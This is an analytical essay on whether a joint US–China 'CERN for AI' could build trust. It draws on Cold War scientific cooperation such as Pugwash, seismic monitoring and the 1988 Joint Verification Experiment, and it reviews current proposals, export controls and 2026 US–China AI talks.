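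Physics laboratories do badly by this standard. The Soviet Union gained a particle separator and training from its 1967 agreement with CERN, and would have wanted them whatever its intentions were in Europe. Iran has given up little for its seat on the SESAME Council, and the seat does not restrict what it can do to Israel. Governments could share particle physics because doing so gave away nothing important to their security, so their willingness to share it revealed little about their intentions.

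Kydd's argument is limited because his model treats each state as a single actor with fixed preferences. It therefore leaves out the effects that defenders of shared laboratories hope for, which are that contact will change what people in a government want or strengthen the moderates among them. The best place to look for such effects is in the cases where scientists did influence governments.

### Pugwash and the arms race

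The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants came as individuals, but some had close ties to their governments. Jerome Wiesner, who attended a meeting in Moscow in late 1960, became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that networks of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. His cases, based on Soviet archives and interviews, show information and ideas passing through scientists to leaders, as the channel claim requires.

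Washington wanted any ban on all nuclear tests to include inspections of the sites of suspicious tremors, because it could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors on each side's territory. That December Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

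The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks failed. Khrushchev believed the Americans had already agreed to his number, partly because of informal conversations between Soviet officials and Americans, including Wiesner. The Americans denied making such an offer. The episode shows that scientists could carry a technical idea to a head of government, but also that unofficial talks could leave the two sides with different ideas of what had been said. In 1963 the governments signed a narrower treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and needed no inspectors.

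Agreement on missile defence took longer. At a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would only make the other side build more missiles. Most Soviet participants found this odd because defending one's population seemed plainly good to them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still took that view when he met President Johnson in 1967. The scientists kept meeting, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

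Evangelista credits these discussions with persuading influential Soviet scientists of the American argument. That is plausible, and the scientists probably helped Soviet officials to see a treaty as in their interest, but the Soviet leadership also had other reasons to sign. Its own missile defence system around Moscow worked poorly, and in 1969 the US Congress had approved an American one that was likely to be better.

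### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. It also said Moscow had probably broken a 1974 treaty, signed but not ratified, that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons.

The accusation relied on American estimates of the size of Soviet explosions, which were based on the strength of the tremors and experience from the American test site in Nevada. But the hard rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produces a stronger signal there. Many seismologists thought that the suspicious Soviet tests had been within the limit. Measurements near the site could help settle the question.

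In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around both countries' nuclear test sites. Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist, led the work for the American group, and Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president and an adviser to Gorbachev, obtained Soviet permission. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

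A private group had obtained permission for foreign monitoring on Soviet territory, which Soviet negotiators had refused for decades. In August the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American nuclear tests if Moscow allowed such monitoring, but Congress dropped the measure before Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik that October. The project weakened the argument that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign monitors.

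The stations were a weaker signal of Soviet intentions than they seemed. The Soviet Union was not testing when they opened, so it had little to hide, and when it resumed testing in 1987 the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. A government that meant to cheat could have accepted those terms. Still, the stations' data on the local rock were useful whatever Moscow intended.

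### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments then let each other's weapons scientists measure a nuclear explosion, in what they called the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American test in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk.

The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment compared two ways of measuring the size of a nuclear explosion. The Americans preferred to lay a cable in a hole beside the bomb and record how fast the shock wave crushed it, which is accurate but requires people and equipment at the site. The Soviets preferred to use seismic waves, which they could record from a distance. Using both methods on the same explosions let each side check the other's figures. The results helped negotiators write new verification rules, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990. The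 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December.

Here Kydd's condition holds much better than at CERN. A state that planned to exceed the limit would have good reason to keep foreign experts and their cables away from its test shafts, while a state that meant to comply would lose much less by admitting them. The experiment could have raised trust even if the teams had disliked each other, because what mattered to both governments was the measurement.

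The private project contributed only indirectly to the 1988 experiment. The Reagan administration had already been urging Moscow to accept the cable method, and official negotiators arranged the exchange. Cochran and Velikhov helped make foreign monitors on Soviet soil seem normal, and Gorbachev's wider change of policy accounted for the rest.

### The weapons laboratories after 1991

The experiment also introduced American and Soviet weapons designers to each other. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, later edited *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), in which American and Russian participants trace their cooperation in the 1990s partly to those meetings. Viktor Mikhailov, who took part for the Soviet side, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992.

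After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and Russia both worried that plutonium and enriched uranium could be stolen. Workers in Russia's closed nuclear cities were no longer paid reliably. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Their scientists began joint physics experiments, and from 1994 American laboratories worked directly with Russian institutes to improve locks, sensors and accounting for nuclear material.

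Hecker and his colleagues describe the personal trust they built as essential. Their account is more persuasive than most praise from insiders because they had to let former enemies see how they guarded bomb material. The work also gave governments something they cared about, because American money and equipment improved security at Russian sites whether or not anyone's feelings changed.

That trust did not protect the programme when relations between the governments worsened. Russian officials restricted access in the 2000s, and after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 Moscow told Washington that it would end most of the remaining work to secure nuclear material in Russia. Many of the people who had known one another for twenty years were still working, but they could not continue the programme without their governments.

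### Did it matter that they worked on the dispute?

In all these cases the scientists worked on the dispute itself, on questions such as how to detect a test, whether missile defences were dangerous, how large an explosion had been, or how to keep plutonium from thieves. Governments needed the answers before they could agree, so the scientists had something to offer that ambassadors did not. A physicist who had made a friend and measured kaons at CERN could not give a minister that kind of answer.

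Civilian cooperation may still have helped to prepare people for the channel that arms control later used. Velikhov directed the Soviet fusion programme, whose scientists had exchanged results with the West since the late 1950s. Roald Sagdeev, another of Gorbachev's scientific advisers, was also a plasma physicist and ran the Soviet space research institute. Both knew American scientists before they needed to talk to them about weapons. Cooperation could have this effect only because such people also had access to their leaders, which few physicists have.

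### The objection that leaders chose when to listen

Sceptics reply, with a good deal of evidence, that scientists had influence only when Soviet leaders wanted to hear them. In 1961 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to politicians. In 1980 the authorities exiled Sakharov to Gorky for his dissent. In December 1986 Gorbachev telephoned to tell him he could return. Sakharov's views had changed far less than his access to the leadership, and within months Gorbachev followed advice similar to his by agreeing to negotiate on medium-range missiles without first settling the dispute over Reagan's planned missile defences.

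The same applies to monitoring. Soviet scientists proposed seismic stations on Soviet territory in 1962, but Americans did not install the first ones near the test site until 1986, under Gorbachev, who wanted a test ban. The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth go further, arguing in a 2000 article that economic decline forced Moscow to retreat from the Cold War. If they are right, someone would have given Gorbachev the arguments he needed even without Pugwash.

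Evangelista accepts that scientists' access depended on leaders, and includes this in his explanation. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but one who did could change policy quickly because nobody lower down could block the decision. When Gorbachev opened up the system, it became easier for scientists to be heard, but also for the generals and industrial managers who opposed them. Evangelista also argues that a leader who wants change still has to choose a particular one. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev reasons to spend less on weapons, but it does not explain why he let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

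That reply seems right about the content of Soviet policy but less convincing about its timing. The scientists had workable proposals ready, some of them twenty years old, and a new leader with different aims adopted them. Such channels are worth keeping open for that reason, but they need a willing government, and nothing in these cases suggests that scientists can make an unwilling one listen.

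### The missing statistics

Case studies can mislead because historians write about the exchanges that seem to have mattered. A statistical study of many pairs of rival states could test whether relations improved more between those with scientific agreements than between those without. No published study appears to do this convincingly.

The closest research concerns international organisations in general. In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom examined whether states that belong to the same organisations fight less. They found that most organisations made little difference, and that those that did tended to have strong institutions and a mandate to deal with security. This fits the pattern in the Cold War cases, though their study was not designed to examine science.

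The missing study would have the same problem as the early research on contact, because friendly governments sign more scientific agreements. Researchers cannot assign treaties at random, but they could look for agreements whose timing depended on something other than politics. One candidate is the exchange between CERN and Dubna, which had to wait until an accelerator was finished.

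## What does this record imply for a CERN for AI meant to build trust?

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers several different proposals, and many of them leave rivals out. The most detailed European one, *Building CERN for AI* from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes an institution that would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Its founding members would be the states of the EU and the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Its purpose would be to make Europe more competitive and AI systems more reliable. The history of SESAME and the Cold War exchanges has little bearing on a laboratory of friendly states.

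A smaller group of writers wants the United States and China in one project, and for them the history matters a great deal.

### Proposals that include China

The boldest proposal is Goldstein and Salib's (2025) *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They argue that a race for military AI could lead to war before anyone has won it, because a country that was falling behind might attack while it still could. They do not think disarmament would appeal to either side, because a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose the medicines and wealth it might bring, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like schools.

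Goldstein and Salib see a way out because a trained model is computer code, which costs almost nothing to copy, so a leader could end its rival's disadvantage at once by sharing. But a bare promise to share would not be credible, since either government could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. They therefore want the two countries to build the best AI laboratory in the world together, perhaps by merging OpenAI with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it. The laboratory would produce one base model, which each country would adapt to its own politics and values, and the two countries would divide the computing power for running the finished models about equally. Researchers would also take ideas home. Companies regard such leaks as a fault, but Goldstein and Salib write that "leaks are a feature" between rivals who need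 to advance together.

This plan relies very little on trust between colleagues. Each government would feel safe because it had the best model, whatever it thought of the other government. But a government can be sure it has the best model only if it knows the other isn't hiding a better one, which is the problem the joint laboratory was supposed to solve. The leaks make this harder, because a secret national project could use everything the joint laboratory learned while sharing none of its own discoveries. Goldstein and Salib count on the joint laboratory having so much talent and computing power that nobody else could keep up. That might work if both governments put nearly all their resources into it, but each would have to inspect the other's data centres to confirm that it had.

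Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, treats leaks as a danger. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and follow a fixed order. It would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. Next it would pool safety research and agree on a plan for building more powerful systems. The members would combine their resources to build AI well beyond human ability only after that, and would then share the benefits worldwide. Brundage suggests dividing the project's discoveries among separate groups so that no single defector could take them all, but he worries that too much of this would make outsiders suspicious.

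Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start, joined early by its closest intelligence partners and by countries important for making chips. He thinks the coalition cannot put off the question of China for long, and that China might join if the security work goes well and happens in the open. He concedes that trust between the United States and China is very low or non-existent. He therefore proposes small matched steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, another would do the same, and the first would then go to 3 per cent. Governments could also sign commitments that bind them only once enough others have signed.

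The small steps in Brundage's plan have the best historical support, since the exchange between CERN and Dubna began with three visitors. Other parts would be hard for China to accept. For example, he suggests that the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, might regularly test the project's defences. A Chinese government would be unlikely to put its best work in a building whose weak points the NSA knew.

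In *From Russia With Love*, the economist Stephen Roach credits the International Space Station's survival to a design that made the partners physically dependent on each other. Russia supplied the thrusters and the United States the solar power, so neither could run the station alone, and the partnership continued after both the annexation of Crimea and the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Roach would like American and Chinese scientists to build similar dependence into large projects, including AI.

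A reader replied to Roach that the station was a bounded project, whereas AI is also an industry and a source of military power. A more basic difficulty follows from Goldstein and Salib's own point about copying. Unlike a partner who leaves the space station, one who leaves an AI laboratory can take the model with him. The two countries might depend on each other while building a model, but that dependence would largely end once it was finished.

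### A laboratory or a treaty?

Some people who take the danger from advanced AI very seriously think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They believe the danger would fall most if the leading companies stopped competing and merged their work, which no government is close to arranging. Politicians might fund a new public laboratory, but it would probably trail the companies by two or three generations of models. An institute limited to safety research would be easier to set up but would not change the companies' incentives. These critics think the world is shorter of enforcement and political will than of research. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

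The record of the physics laboratories supports much of the critics' argument. None of them made an unwilling government cooperate, and Wilson's merger of CERN, IHEP and Fermilab failed even though both superpowers favoured joint facilities. But a treaty with inspections also needs willing governments, and they would have to give up more for it than for a laboratory. The nuclear precedent also doesn't fully fit the critics' order of events, because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors much of their present work. Inspectors need methods as well as a mandate, and scientists had worked on ways to detect nuclear tests for years before governments agreed on monitoring. The critics' argument is therefore strong against a joint laboratory for building models and weaker against research on how to inspect.

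Brundage raises the comparison with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. He thinks AI may go better because private companies, not armies, developed it, and because the supply chain for chips is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of an essential machine. These are real differences, but his plan shares a weakness with Baruch's. In 1946 the United States wanted to keep its bombs until international control was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection while it was still behind. China would be in much the same position if it joined an American-led coalition after the early steps.

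Speed is another difficulty. CERN took more than four years to get from a public proposal to a ratified convention, even though its founders were on friendly terms. If the United States and China began now and moved at the same pace, their laboratory would have its founding treaty in 2031.

### Checking the conditions one by one

Cooperation in physics worked best under five conditions. An AI laboratory that built frontier models, the most capable systems that exist, would meet them to a very different degree than one that only studied how to make AI safe.

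| Condition | Physics laboratories | Joint frontier laboratory | Joint safety laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value | Mostly met | Not met | Depends on the subject |
| Open results | Met | Not met | Mostly possible |
| Each side wants what the other has | Met at Serpukhov, not at CERN in 2022 | Met, but the United States restricts what China wants | Met, but each side guards its models |
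| Neutral host | Met in Geneva and Jordan | Little help while chips need American licences | Possible with modest equipment |
| Governments already inclined to talk | Usually met | Partly met | Partly met |

**Military value.** Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory because they expect AI to decide which country is militarily supreme. That expectation is also the main reason to doubt that governments would agree to one. Cold War officials let a particle separator go to Serpukhov but refused a laser. None of the shared laboratories in this history developed a technology that its member states expected to decide a war between them.

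CERN's origins suggest the same limit. Seifert argues that American officials backed CERN partly because it would have accelerators and no reactors. In his account, they also wanted it to tie West Germany into Europe and produce science useful to the United States, while slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert supports a European CERN for AI, and he half-jokingly labels his informal essay propaganda. He infers some of these motives from public histories without proving them, but Dijkgraaf likewise writes that Washington steered Europeans towards particle physics. If CERN worked because its founders left out the dangerous part, the closest equivalent for AI would stay away from frontier models.

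Particle physicists publish nearly everything. A frontier laboratory on Brundage's plan would keep its model weights secret and protect them better than any company does today. A safety laboratory could publish most of its work, with exceptions such as methods for getting round a model's safeguards.

Western Europeans wanted to use the Serpukhov accelerator for its high energy, and the Soviet side wanted Western European instruments. In AI, China most clearly wants advanced American chips. The United States would gain access to China's scientific community. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) reports that Chinese authors now appear on almost 30 per cent of the world's papers, about twice the American share. But Washington restricts chips because it thinks they matter for security, and Goldstein and Salib's proposal to divide computing power equally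 would require it to give up its main advantage. The size of that sacrifice would make it a very convincing signal of peaceful intentions, but also makes an American president unlikely to agree to it.

A safety laboratory needs less hardware. Its researchers would mainly want to study the other side's best models, which each country has reason to guard. The exchange would also start out uneven, because Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret. Americans can already study a good deal of Chinese work without a joint laboratory.

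As CERN's neutral host, Switzerland helped the laboratory by interpreting export bans generously. A neutral government has much less room to do that with AI chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres. A laboratory in one of those countries that gave Chinese researchers access to such chips, even if only for safety research, would be doing what the rule aims to prevent. American rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.

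Controls on models have been less settled. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced secret model weights, but in May the Trump administration said it would drop the rule. China has its own restrictions, including a 2021 Data Security Law that Roach says has raised the question of reciprocal treatment for shared data. Its commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

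**Governments inclined to talk.** Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, so the political opening that usually came before physics agreements may exist. But the climate for researchers depends on more than the two presidents. American and Chinese scientists published about 55,000 papers together in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022. The decline roughly followed the start of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that began in 2018. Simon and Wagner found that, over a decade, joint work grew by 78 per cent on the genetics of disease and by 42 per cent on seismic imaging, but fell sharply in the most sensitive areas of engineering. Their figures fit the Cold War pattern, in which contact lasted longest in subjects that worried nobody.

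The two governments renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, adding rules on reciprocity and data security and a way to settle disputes. They left AI out, so even an AI safety laboratory would need a separate agreement.

### Safety topics that rivals could share

A safety laboratory would still have to choose its subjects carefully. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses each of four research areas against four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

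Bucknall and colleagues judge verification to be one of the two easier areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developers used to train it or whether they trained it on a particular set of data. This does not usually make a model more capable. But an inspector in a data centre may learn what chips and security systems it has, and a partner who helps to write the checking software may leave a hidden way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing checking tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also suggest limiting what inspectors can record, as the Open Skies Treaty did by fixing the resolution of the sensors on observation flights. Governments can still leave an agreement that has good instruments, as the United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

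The other easier area is writing shared protocols. Officials and scientists could agree on what counts as an AI incident, which test results should make a developer stop, or how to protect weights without revealing any. Little can leak, because the participants are writing down things they already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own interests. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, set a modest precedent for cooperation when they took part in the interim international report on the safety of advanced AI in May 2024.

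Bucknall and colleagues consider shared infrastructure and evaluations harder. A computer cluster intended for safety experiments could also train a dangerous system. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, may require secrets. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, testers may need to know a lot about the weapon or the grid. But simple testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, carries little risk.

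These are informed judgements, not measurements, and the paper does not compare the benefits of the four areas. Safety research can also improve capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers is a well-known safety technique that also made models more useful.

The subjects ranked safest for Americans and Chinese to share require the least daily work together, which is a problem for anyone who wants a laboratory in order to build trust. A committee that meets a few times a year can write protocols, and engineers have to try out verification methods at each country's own data centres, so neither task needs a shared building with a permanent staff. Studies of contact between hostile groups suggest that people change their attitudes most when they depend on each other every day, as the builders of a CERN detector do. Contact already exists, since China has been the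 largest foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers since 2017.

### An institute in Singapore passes through three shocks

Suppose the United States and China set up a joint AI safety institute in Singapore, which has close ties to both. Sixty researchers work there on verification and protocols, publish their results and use a small cluster of American chips. Both governments have seats on its council and together pay most of the budget. Three things then go wrong.

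**An export-control dispute.** Suppose that in the institute's second year Washington refuses a licence for new chips and Beijing forbids its researchers to send data abroad. The Cold War record points to delay and improvisation, as when CERN was equipping Serpukhov, and the institute would probably carry on with older chips and published models. The record of 2022 suggests a slow decline, in which existing projects continue but money, parts and new staff stop arriving. SESAME coped with Iran's unpaid pledge because European governments filled much of the gap. An institute with two main funders would need Singapore or someone else to do the same. All three records suggest the institute would survive, but in poorer condition.

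An espionage case might begin with Singaporean police arresting a visiting researcher for passing on an unpublished way to defeat one of the institute's checking tools. The early Cold War is the most discouraging precedent, because spying accusations in 1947 nearly ended Soviet scientists' contact with the West. Governments sometimes used later exchanges to spy too, but those exchanges had little worth stealing and continued. In 2024, a Ukrainian warning that CERN's agreement with JINR gave Russian spies a back door into CERN did not persuade enough members to end the agreement. Iran stayed in SESAME even after killings of scientists that it blamed on Israel.

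Governments would therefore probably keep the institute open, especially if it had few secrets. Individual researchers might be harder to keep. The number of joint papers fell after 2017 even though there was no general ban on working together. An engineer who expects questions from the security services, or trouble for relatives at home, can decide not to apply, as the Iranians who were afraid to publish with an Israeli colleague did. The institute could lose most of its applicants even if both member governments stayed.

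**A military crisis.** If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States sent warships, the institute would have some chance of surviving, because CERN's exchange with the Soviet laboratories continued through the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. But American and Soviet forces did not face each other directly in either case, and most of CERN's members were not parties to the conflict. The Sino-Soviet quarrel is a closer match, and China left Dubna during it.

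Going by 2022, the outcome depends heavily on which other countries are members. If the council included many American allies and could expel a member by a two-thirds vote, China would be in Russia's position. If the United States and China were the only voting members, neither could expel the other, but either could call its staff home. SESAME is the most hopeful precedent, because Israel and Iran both remained members while at war. But a similar institute in Singapore might keep the United States and China as members and have almost nobody at work. Singapore would also be under pressure from both governments, and a host can become a target, as Jordan did.

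If the institute did last through all three shocks, it would most likely be because neither government had put much of value into it. The institute would then have supported the contact claim, but given each government very little evidence of the other's intentions.

A joint frontier laboratory would probably fail in the first dispute, because it could not remain the best in the world with old chips. Each side would then leave with a copy of the newest model and everything its researchers had learned. Whichever government had contributed more would have helped its rival catch up just as relations were getting worse. Both governments can foresee this, which gives them a reason not to start the laboratory.

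### The reply that AI is a shared danger

Supporters of a joint laboratory can answer that physics is the wrong comparison, because nobody needed a particle accelerator to avoid a disaster. AI might threaten the United States and China at once, through an accident, a theft by criminals or a system its developers could not control. Goldstein and Salib recall that Reagan asked Gorbachev in 1985 whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they could. They think AI puts the United States and China in a similar position.

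A shared danger changes what scientists can offer. In the arms control cases, scientists could give governments the answers they needed about the dispute itself. Bucknall and colleagues give an example that required neither a laboratory nor much trust. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. An unauthorised launch by either side would have endangered both, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A government that found a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself without permission might likewise want its rival to have it.

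A more ambitious project could adapt the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 to AI. Each country could run a training job of a known size at one of its own data centres and let the other's engineers estimate how much computing it used. One team might read tamper-resistant counters on the chips, and another might work from the site's electricity use, measured from outside. Comparing the two results would show how accurate each method was before anyone relied on it in a treaty.

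AI would be harder to measure than nuclear testing. A nuclear test shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, but a developer can spread training over several sites and later improve the finished model with much less computing. Each government would also have to believe in the danger. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching, and opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Danger can also work against cooperation, because each government would want to be the first to have a technology powerful enough to frighten both. Nuclear weapons were a shared danger from 1949, yet foreign seismologists did not reach the area around the main Soviet test site until 1986.

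The reply is still the best argument for joint scientific work between the two countries. But it supports shared measurements, warnings and safety devices, and gives much less reason to develop frontier models in a single institution.

### Where the American–Chinese dialogue stands

The United States and China have so far chosen talks and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a broader agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, to set up the channel and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to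 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement kept to "artificial intelligence".

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Washington expected the talks to lead to exchanges of good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to a direct line for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The subjects he listed are close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rank among the easier ones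 to share.

Two of the imagined shocks happened on a small scale over the next nine days. Washington announced its new chip rule on 16 November. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations a smear, and Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security were compromised. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November and spoke warmly of each other, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

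Xi and Trump announced no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. That would go further than the two countries' November 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, so for now the only evidence for it is Bessent's word, and it includes no means of verifying it.

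As of 24 November, neither government appeared to have reported a separate November round of the dialogue or said that the incident channel was working. Neither has publicly proposed a joint laboratory. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce between their countries runs until 10 January 2027.
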